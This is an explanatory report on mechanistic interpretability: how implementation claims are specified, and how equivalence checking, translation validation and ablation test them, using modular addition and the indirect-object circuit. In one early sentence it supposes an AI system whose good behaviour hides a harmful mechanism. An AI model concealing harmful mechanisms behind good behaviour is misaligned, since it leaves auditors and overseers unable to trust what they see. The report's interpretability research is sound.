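# What evidence shows that a neural network implements a claimed algorithm

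## What it means to claim that a network implements an algorithm

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers in this field often state their findings as a claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims that Llama, Meta's family of large language models, uses ordinary base-10 addition when reasoning about cyclic concepts.

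The claim that a network implements an algorithm goes beyond the network's behaviour, and some practical questions depend on how the network works inside. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a harmful mechanism lies behind a system's good behaviour. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour is weak evidence on such questions. Researchers disagree about what evidence would be strong enough. Some remove parts of the network and measure the damage. Others rewrite the network as a program, swap its internal values between runs, prove theorems from its weights, or deduce estimates from the weights without a full proof. Comparing these methods requires being clear about what the claim asserts.

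### Inside a trained network

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear rule before passing the results on. These intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay the same. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in many small steps, so that the outputs on a set of examples come closer to the desired ones. The network's procedure therefore comes from training rather than from a programmer.

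Most language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention heads then move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and adds a weighted mix of their contents. Next, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of neurons, processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and, in the simplest common version, outputs zero if the sum is negative. Finally, the unembedding matrix produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

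Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in this sense we already know every low-level causal fact about it. Networks are often compared to compiled computer programs, a comparison Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. An engineer can inspect each machine instruction without knowing what the program does. Reverse-engineering the program means finding a shorter description, with meaningful variables and steps, and showing that it fits.

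### Function and algorithm

A function fixes which output goes with each input. An algorithm is a way of getting from one to the other, and a single function usually has many. Mergesort and quicksort, the stock example in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017), both sort a list, by quite different steps. A smaller example is a pair of programs that add three numbers:

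```
Left:    s = a + b    output s + c
Right:   t = b + c    output a + t
```

Given 1, 2 and 3, both programs output 6, but halfway through, Left has stored 3 and Right has stored 5. If someone overwrites the stored value with 10 at that point, Left outputs 13 and Right outputs 11. A tester who can only supply inputs and read outputs can never tell the two programs apart.

Interpretability researchers use this example too. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced their method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a hypothetical network that runs Left. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used a real network. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then treated Left, Right and a program that stores a+c as competing hypotheses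 about its middle layers. They also note that there are infinitely many candidate programs, because one can always add useless steps to a program without changing its output.

The boundary between one algorithm and another is less clear than the example suggests. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures the intuitive idea of "the same algorithm". One of their cases is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version divides and keeps the remainder. A version closer to Euclid's text repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. The difference disappears on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, when each number is written as a row of strokes, because the natural way to divide is then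 by repeated subtraction.

The same problem arises with networks. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a simple task, while another run with about the same accuracy needed five. Whether these are two algorithms or one algorithm spread over different numbers of heads depends on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm.

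### What a complete claim has to fix

"This network runs Left" is therefore too vague to test. A complete implementation claim specifies five things, most of which appear in the formal definition in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024).

In a claim that a network implements an algorithm, "the network" means one particular set of trained weights. Naming only the design is not specific enough, because training the same design again can produce a different solution. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a network whose wiring follows that of the fruit fly's visual system, found that the circuits it recovered varied between trained copies of the model. It recommends stating which trained solution a mechanistic claim holds for.

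The claim must also specify an input domain, because a network might run Left on whole numbers from 1 to 10 and do something else on larger ones. The domain can be a set, in which case the claim covers every member, or a probability distribution, in which case rare inputs carry little weight.

The claim must also specify the algorithm and its level of detail. For Left, this means stating whether the claim covers only the fact that the network adds a and b, or also how it performs the addition.

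The alignment map links the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a version that assigns each variable its own group of activations and gives a rule for computing the variable's value from them. Any remaining activations go into a leftover group. For Left, the map might assign s to a dozen neurons in the third layer and define its value as a weighted sum of their activations, rounded to a whole number. Without a map, the claim is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that s is stored somewhere else.

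Finally, a claim needs a measure of the mismatch between network and algorithm and a limit on how much is tolerated, because trained networks rarely match a tidy program perfectly. Palumbo and colleagues measure the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If N(x) is the network's answer on input x and A(x) is the algorithm's, they require at minimum that N(x) = A(x) with probability at least 1 − ε, for x drawn from the stated distribution. They set similar limits for the internal steps. The choice of measure matters as much as the limit, since a network can have a tiny error on outputs and a large one on intermediate values.

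### Five claims of rising strength

Even with all five parts in place, people mean different things by "implements". In rough order of ambition, and with Left as the example, they may mean any of the following:

1. A component matters. Removing or changing some part of the network changes its sums.
2. The outputs agree. The network and Left give the same answer on the stated inputs.
3. An internal variable is present and used. Some activations carry the value of a+b, and later layers rely on that value to produce the answer.
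4. Every step corresponds. The network forms a+b from a and b, keeps c available, and then combines the two, each at the place the alignment map names.
5. Nothing else in the network contributes. Apart from the mapped parts, no other route affects the answer by more than the tolerated error.

The claims do not form a strict logical order. A component can matter in a network whose outputs look nothing like Left's, and a network that runs Right fully satisfies the second claim for Left. The gaps between the claims are still wide, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that neuroscientists encountered several of them decades ago. For example, information about what a person is looking at can be recovered from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise the object. The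 third claim requires both presence and use because information can be present without being used. Hu and colleagues also distinguish knowing that a part has an effect from knowing what operation it performs, and knowing the operations from knowing how they depend on one another. These two distinctions account for most of the difference between the first and fourth claims.

The fifth claim is easy to overlook. Suppose a network runs Left and also holds a memorised table of sums, and both add to the logit of the right answer. Every step of Left is present and has an effect, but "the network implements Left" omits the table's contribution. Mixtures like this occur, at least during training.

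A stronger claim is also easier to get wrong. Pîslar and colleagues note that a hypothesis with no internal structure is trivially faithful to any network that gives the right answers, and that each added piece of structure is another chance to be wrong. A success at the fourth level is therefore much more informative than a success at the second. The question throughout this report is which of these five claims each kind of evidence supports.

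### A real case: addition modulo 113

The best-known claim of this kind concerns a very small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the correct answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network reads three tokens, "a b =", and produces 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each possible answer c. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and its vectors have 128 entries. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It first memorised those, and much later began to answer nearly all the others correctly, which is known as grokking.

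According to Nanda and colleagues, the final network represents numbers as rotations. The claimed algorithm uses five frequencies, wₖ = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and has three steps.

First, the embedding matrix turns each input into sines and cosines:

cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb), sin(wₖb)

These are the coordinates of points on a circle at angles wₖa and wₖb. Adding 113 to a moves its point around the circle exactly k times, back to where it started, so the wrap-around of modular arithmetic needs no separate step.

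Second, the attention heads and the MLP combine the two angles, using the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

Third, the MLP's output weights and the unembedding matrix rotate back by each candidate answer c:

cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b)) sin(wₖc)

For a given c, the factors cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants, so fixed weights can supply them and this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. The same matrices add up the five frequencies. The logit for c is then, up to a positive weight on each term,

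cos(w₁₄(a+b−c)) + cos(w₃₅(a+b−c)) + cos(w₄₁(a+b−c)) + cos(w₄₂(a+b−c)) + cos(w₅₂(a+b−c))

This sum is largest at the correct answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle wₖ(a+b−c) is a whole number of turns exactly when 113 divides k(a+b−c). Since 113 is prime and divides none of the five values of k, it must then divide a+b−c, which means c is the correct answer. At that c, all five cosines equal 1 and the sum is 5. At every other c, each cosine is less than 1, so the sum is smaller.

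By this argument, one frequency would be enough to put the right answer first, but the margin would be small. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full 113. The cosine for k = 35 at that offset is −0.990, so adding it removes the false peak. For 100 + 50, with equal weights on all five terms, the correct answer 37 scores 5, the answer 45 scores about 1.4, and the next-highest answers, 16 away from 37 on either side, score about 2.6. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the frequencies are random, their number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus for the right answer to very likely lead by a margin proportional to that number.

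This claim covers the five parts of a complete claim fairly well. The network is a single trained model, and the five frequencies are specific to it. Four more training runs from other random starts each produced a different set of three or four frequencies. The domain is small enough to check in full. The algorithm is explicit, and each of its steps is matched to a part of the network. The tolerated error is the least well specified of the five. Nanda and colleagues report how closely various parts of the network fit the formulas and how the network performs after ablations, but they set no limit on the error in advance. Palumbo and colleagues later restated the claim with explicit maps and an error for each step.

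Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, which sounds as strong as the fourth claim and perhaps the fifth. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the approach to multiplication, still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered, although rival accounts of what such networks do had appeared by then.

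## What software engineers require before calling two programs equivalent

When a compiler turns source code into machine code, or a designer replaces a circuit with a faster one, engineers have to show that the new version still does what the old one did. The claim that a neural network implements an algorithm has the same form, with the network as the new version and the algorithm as the old one.

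### Testing and its limits

The obvious check is to run both programs on many inputs and compare the outputs. If any output differs, the programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs don't rule out a difference on an untested input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Random testing supports a weaker conclusion than equivalence. If two programs disagree on a fraction p of inputs, then n random tests all miss the disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a million tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. That may be enough for a claim about typical inputs, but not for a claim about every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, and 3 in a million of those is about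 10³³ pairs. The estimate also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't apply to inputs that someone has chosen to make the programs disagree.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra's essay also gives an exception to his remark. If the set of inputs is finite, a tester can try them all. The network that adds modulo 113 has so few possible inputs that a computer can quickly check whether it always gives the same answer as the claimed algorithm. But an exhaustive test compares only outputs, so it would show no difference between Left and Right, the two programs for adding three whole numbers.

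### Why no general procedure exists

For programs that can loop indefinitely, no procedure can decide equivalence in every case. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops on x. Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker. They could write a program Q that ignores its input, runs P on x and then outputs 0, and use the checker to compare Q with a program that outputs 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P stops on x, so the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

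Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The theorem covers the property "computes the same function as algorithm A".

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent. It also does not apply to programs that run for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs, as most neural networks do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes neural networks as graphs of operations without loops. Even recurrent networks, which appear to contain a loop, repeat it only once for each item in the input. The obstacle to proving equivalence for networks on a bounded domain is therefore the amount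 of computation required.

### Searching for an input that makes a difference

Hardware engineers often compare two circuits by joining them into one, which they call a miter. For circuits built from logic gates without memory, the method has four steps:

1. Connect both circuits to the same input wires.
2. Feed each pair of corresponding outputs into a gate that gives 1 when they differ.
3. Combine those gates into a single wire that carries 1 if any pair differs.
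4. Ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, for an input that sets this wire to 1.

Suppose the first circuit computes x AND (y OR z) and the second computes (x AND y) OR (x AND z). If x is 0, both output 0. If x is 1, both output y OR z. These two cases cover all eight inputs, so the circuits are equivalent. If the designer forgot a gate and the second circuit instead computes (x AND y) OR z, the solver can return x = 0, y = 0, z = 1, where the first circuit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

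The solver in this example didn't have to try all eight inputs, because setting x to 0 ruled out four at once. On a large circuit, similar reasoning can rule out far too many inputs to test one by one. Anyone can also check a counterexample by running it, and when none exists, many solvers can write out a proof that a much simpler program can verify.

Engineers can speed up the search by first proving that certain wires in one circuit always carry the same values as certain wires in the other. This works well when the designs are similar. The matching wires only aid the search, and the final result still concerns only the outputs.

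### Equal outputs with unequal steps

A different kind of proof follows two programs through their steps. Proving programs correct piece by piece goes back at least to 1949, when Turing verified a program for computing factorials. Albarghouthi recounts that Turing proved a small result about each instruction, then combined these into a proof about the whole program.

To show that two programs are equivalent, engineers look for a simulation relation, a rule that matches states of one program with states of the other. It must meet three conditions. First, the starting states correspond whenever the inputs are the same. Second, if two states correspond and one program takes a step, the other can take one or more steps to a state that corresponds to the new one. Third, whenever two final states correspond, their outputs are equal. By induction, the programs then produce the same output for every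 input.

The program Left stores s = a + b and outputs s + c. Suppose a compiler translates it into machine code that puts a + b in a register r, adds c to r and outputs the result. The natural relation between the two versions is that, after the first step, r = s and both hold the same c. This relation holds because both have computed a + b, and it makes the outputs equal because both then add c. The proof shows that the machine code produces the same answers as Left and forms the same intermediate value.

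Right stores t = b + c and outputs a + t, so the relation s = t fails immediately. There is another relation that works, however:

s + c = a + t

Halfway through, both sides equal a + b + c, and in the last step each program outputs its own side. This valid simulation relation proves that Left and Right agree on all whole numbers, but it does not show that they perform the same steps, because it never matches s with any single value inside Right. The relation also fails if someone overwrites both stored values with 10, as in the earlier example.

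The existence of some simulation relation between two programs shows only that they produce equal outputs. Showing that they take the same steps also requires restricting which relations count, for example to those that give each variable of the algorithm its own counterpart in the other program. In a claim about a network, an alignment map provides this restriction.

Even the proof of equal outputs depends on the domain. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers with a limited number of digits, rounding off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, if a is 10¹⁶, b is −10¹⁶ and c is 1, Left outputs 1 and Right outputs 0, because rounding removes the 1 when Right adds it to −10¹⁶. Neural networks use this rounded arithmetic throughout.

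### Checking each translation

A compiler is a large program with bugs of its own, and there are two ways to gain confidence in its output. One is to prove the compiler correct once and for all. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a realistic C compiler with such a proof. The other way is to check each program the compiler produces instead of verifying the compiler. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed this in 1998 and called it translation validation.

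A validator picks matching points in the source program and the compiled program, such as the start of each loop. At each point it records which register or memory location holds which source variable. It then proves that if the match holds at one point, it still holds when the two programs reach the next. The result is a simulation relation for that one pair of programs. George Necula showed in 2000 that this was practical for GCC, a widely used C compiler. Necula's validator compared the program before and after each stage of compilation, worked out the match automatically, and handled many of the transformations GCC made while compiling large programs such as the Linux kernel.

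A successful match is conclusive, but if the validator fails to find one, either the compiler may have made a mistake or the validator may not have recognised a legitimate change.

This is the closest software counterpart to an implementation claim. Nobody can prove that training always produces a certain algorithm, so researchers must check each network separately. Engineers also sometimes skip the source code and prove properties of the compiled program directly. One reason, according to Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, is that such a proof does not rely on the compiler being free of bugs. Similarly, a proof about a network's weights requires no trust in the training process.

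### AI-written proofs and what they cover

For most of their history, proofs about real software were too expensive for all but a few critical systems. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI has sharply reduced the effort this takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make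 it crash. They turned each test into a theorem stating that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

The 180 million lines of proof are written in the language of Rocq, a program that checks every inference mechanically, so people can trust the result without reading them. Only the checker needs to be trustworthy, and it is small. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because their mistakes do no harm: the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

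Most of the new proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires. A library proved never to crash can still return wrong answers. One result from the project that produced the new proofs comes closer to equivalence. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

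A checked proof also covers only what someone wrote into the theorem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean, another proof checker. The runs revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but revealed two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover. The blockchain company Category Labs found that a proof can also miss errors where the implementation differs from the formal model of it. When the Ethereum Foundation audited proofs about a virtual machine called SP1, it listed their assumptions, including the correctness of Lean's checker, of the method for extracting a model from the code, and of the translation of the official specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the specification and the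 model. Anyone who wants to prove that a network implements an algorithm will face the same difficulty, since AI can write the proof only after someone has said precisely what the network is supposed to do.

### Comparing two neural networks

Some researchers have applied equivalence checking to neural networks directly. The usual purpose is to confirm that a compressed network can replace the original. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define three versions of equivalence for networks f and g on a domain of inputs:

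- **Strict equivalence:** f(x) = g(x) for every input x.
- **Equivalence within ε:** the distance between f(x) and g(x) is less than ε for every x. The distance may be, for example, the largest difference between any two corresponding outputs.
- **Top-k equivalence:** f and g rank the same k answers highest, in the same order, for every x. With k = 1, this means only that they always choose the same answer.

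Two networks can meet either the second or the third version without meeting the other. If f gives two possible answers the scores 0.51 and 0.49, and g gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the networks choose different answers. Conversely, scores of 0.99 and 0.01 lead to the same choice as 0.51 and 0.49.

Equivalence within ε is also not transitive. Suppose three networks output 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on some input, and ε is 1. The first is within ε of the second and the second is within ε of the third, but the first and third differ by 1.6. So when a researcher simplifies a network and then explains the simplified version, the errors of the two stages can add up.

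To check any of these versions, Eleftheriadis and colleagues build the neural counterpart of a miter. Both networks share the same input variables, and every neuron becomes a constraint. If z is a neuron's weighted sum and h is its output, the constraint for the common type of neuron known as a ReLU is

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

A final constraint requires the outputs to violate the chosen equivalence. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values include an input on which the networks differ. If it proves that no such values exist, the networks are equivalent on the whole domain.

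Equivalence is hard to verify for ReLU networks because each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks violate equivalence within ε is NP-complete. A suggested violation is therefore easy to check, but every known general method can take exponentially long to find one or rule it out. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for violations of top-1 equivalence.

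The sizes that solvers can handle depend heavily on how similar the two networks are. A method from before 2021 worked on pairs of small digit-recognition networks with 84 ReLUs between them. In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave a general-purpose solver ten minutes per question on a laptop, and it found differences much more easily than it proved there were none. The largest separately trained pair that it proved equivalent under any definition had 457 and 437 parameters and took ten-bit inputs. Running both networks on all 1,024 possible inputs would have been much quicker. Without the time limit, the solver took about 25 minutes to confirm that a network with 5.6 million parameters was equivalent to an exact copy of itself. But it ran out of time when comparing a smaller network with a version that differed in just two of its 7,960 parameters.

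Newer tools make use of similarity between the networks. Suppose that corresponding neurons receive x in one network and y in the other. Before the ReLU, their values differ by

(w₁x + b₁) − (w₂y + b₂) = w₁(x − y) + (w₁ − w₂)y + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, scaled by a weight, and the others come from differences in the current layer. VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues (2024), computes bounds on these differences by going through both networks together, layer by layer. The bounds stay tight if the weights are nearly equal. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster than a leading general verifier. The approach did not help with top-1 equivalence, so Teuber and colleagues proposed a weaker property, which requires the second network to agree with the first only where the first is sufficiently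 confident.

The advantage of similarity is hard to use for implementation claims, because a network and a short program are very different objects, and the program has no layers to run in step with the network's. Transformers' attention heads also use softmax, which involves exponentials that most solvers of the kind Eleftheriadis and colleagues used cannot represent exactly. Language models have billions of weights, far too many for these methods to fully prove that a model is equivalent to a readable program.

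### Six criteria for an implementation claim

The software methods suggest six questions to ask about any evidence that a network implements an algorithm. A complete implementation claim already covers the first three. Palumbo and colleagues drew their conditions for a valid interpretation from program analysis.

1. **A stated input domain.** Left and Right agree on whole numbers but not on rounded ones. Albarghouthi makes a similar point about image classifiers: two of them are very unlikely to agree on every possible image, most of which are meaningless noise, so a useful claim restricts the inputs to those that matter.
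2. **A stated equivalence relation.** Two networks can pass under one version of equivalence and fail under another, so the claim has to name the version.
3. **A stated mapping.** The claim also has to restrict the kinds of alignment map allowed. Otherwise a relation such as s + c = a + t can make two different procedures look alike.
4. **Step-by-step correspondence.** Each step of the algorithm has to match a step of the network under the mapping, so that equal outputs are not the only evidence.
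5. **Errors that stay bounded when steps are combined.** Suppose each of three steps in the network is within 0.01 of the algorithm's step, and each step can magnify an incoming error tenfold. The error may reach 0.01 after the first step, 0.11 after the second and 1.11 after the third. Three accurate steps can therefore add up to an inaccurate explanation.
6. **A counterexample or a certificate.** A check should end either with an input on which the claim fails or with a proof that an independent checker accepts.

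These standards apply to the strongest claims. A claim only that a component matters does not require a step-by-step correspondence, and a claim about average behaviour may require only random tests with a stated margin of error.

The claim about addition modulo 113 easily meets the first criterion, but the last two are harder to meet. The measurements of fit that Nanda and colleagues reported do not by themselves bound the combined error, nor do they prove that the steps correspond.

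### Where the analogy strains

A compiler derives a program from its source, but a trained network has no source program. The researcher proposes one after studying the network, and there may be no neat program to find. Albarghouthi calls it unrealistic to prove that a deep network correctly performs a task like recognising cats, because nobody can define the task mathematically. An implementation claim avoids that problem because the proposed algorithm serves as the definition. But if the check fails, the researcher must work out whether the error lies in the algorithm, the mapping or the assumption that a simple explanation exists.

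A second difference is that compiler engineers can usually demand exact agreement and treat any exception as a compiler bug, whereas trained networks rarely match a simple formula exactly. Requiring strict equivalence would therefore rule out almost every interesting claim about networks. A looser standard accepts more true claims but may also accept false ones, and software practice offers little guidance on how much mismatch to allow.

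A network may also mix several algorithms. For example, it might compute both Left's answer and Right's answer and output their average. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, it correctly outputs 6. If someone overwrites its stored value for a + b with 10, the Left half gives 13, the Right half still gives 6, and the network outputs 9.5. Neither program alone predicts 9.5, so neither describes the whole network, although each describes half of it correctly. A validator would reject both programs, but a researcher would want to know to what extent each was right.

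## The case for ablation: removing parts and measuring the damage

In an ablation, a researcher removes a component of the network, runs the network again and measures how much worse it does. This requires only the network and a way to score its behaviour, whereas equivalence checking requires a second program to compare with the network, which researchers often don't have yet. Biologists reason in a similar way when they disable a gene or study a patient with damage to one area of the brain.

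The case for ablation rests on two experiments. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. If a component is both, it seems safe to leave the rest of the network out of the explanation. Both experiments change the network itself, so they also distinguish information the network uses from information that is merely present.

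Ablation is also practical on large models. Testing one ablation takes about as much computation as running the network on the test inputs, and software can automate the search for a circuit. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections between its attention heads, MLP layers, inputs and outputs. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an AI agent to prune these connections on twelve behaviours. The agent then found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training.

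### What replaces the missing part

Later layers still take a component's output as input after a researcher removes the component, so the researcher has to replace that output with another value. There are three common choices. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resampling ablation sets it to its value from a run on another input, which may be random or may differ from the original only in some important detail.

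The choice can change the result a great deal. Take the program Left, which stores s = a + b and outputs s + c. If a, b and c are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, s averages 11. Ablating s then has these effects:

| Replacement for s | Output for 1, 2, 3 (normally 6) | Average squared error over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 137.5 |
| Its mean, 11 | 14 | 16.5 |
| Its value on a random input, such as 7 | 10 | 33 |

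All three replacements remove all information about a and b from s, yet the measured damage differs by a factor of eight. Setting s to zero does the most damage because zero is far from the usual values of s.

Mean and resampling ablation keep activations closer to their normal range, but they preserve any information that the reference inputs share. If every reference sentence ends just before a name, the average activation still encodes that a name comes next.

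### A circuit for indirect objects

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The network gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56.

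Wang and colleagues propose that the network finds all the names, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 of the network's 144 attention heads as the circuit. Some of these heads detect that John has already appeared. Others use that signal to steer the final heads' attention away from John. The final heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to.

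To remove a head, they replaced its output with the average of that output over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. They then applied three tests, using a score F, the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. M is the whole network and C is the circuit.

**Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the score by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original lead.

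**Completeness** requires the circuit to include every part that the network uses. Suppose a network has two separate circuits for a task and succeeds if either one works. One circuit is then perfectly faithful, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the whole network, then measured

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

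This gap should be small for every K, but there are far too many sets to test them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original lead.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that, with K already removed, removing the head too noticeably changes the score. Every head passed, although removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original lead.

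The 87% is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. A smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head was about as faithful, and only the completeness test revealed what it lacked. Wang and colleagues also left all the MLP layers intact. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the network could not do the task, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with parts that the explanation doesn't cover.

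The proposed algorithm did predict a new kind of mistake. If a sentence repeats Mary's name as well as John's, looking for the repeated name no longer singles out John. On such sentences the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

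### Removing frequencies from the addition network

A researcher can also ablate a quantity spread across many neurons. In the network that adds modulo 113, the claimed algorithm uses five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues wrote the network's logits as a sum of waves over all possible inputs, then set chosen waves to zero. They measured how this changed the loss, which rises when the network gives less probability to the right answers.

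Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the other frequencies together reduced the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The algorithm also predicts that the output depends on ten combinations of MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

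These results come close to showing both necessity and sufficiency. They are also more informative than the results of removing a whole attention head, because the algorithm specifies in advance which quantities should matter. However, the improvement in the loss shows a small mismatch, because a network that only ran the algorithm would have nothing harmful left to remove.

Even so, these ablations show only which frequencies the network relies on, not how it combines them. To test the calculation, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%. This experiment tests a proposal for what the neurons compute, so it goes beyond removing parts. But Palumbo and colleagues point out that it tests components separately, so it does not bound their combined error.

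### Networks trained to have small circuits

A circuit can pass these tests and still be too tangled to understand. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

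They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes, such as individual neurons, that kept the loss at or below 0.15 when every other node was frozen at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full network severely damaged performance.

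The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The researchers found these parts by ablation, and the circuit was small enough for them to work out what each part did from its weights and activations.

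The circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the full network close too few brackets. The full network did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

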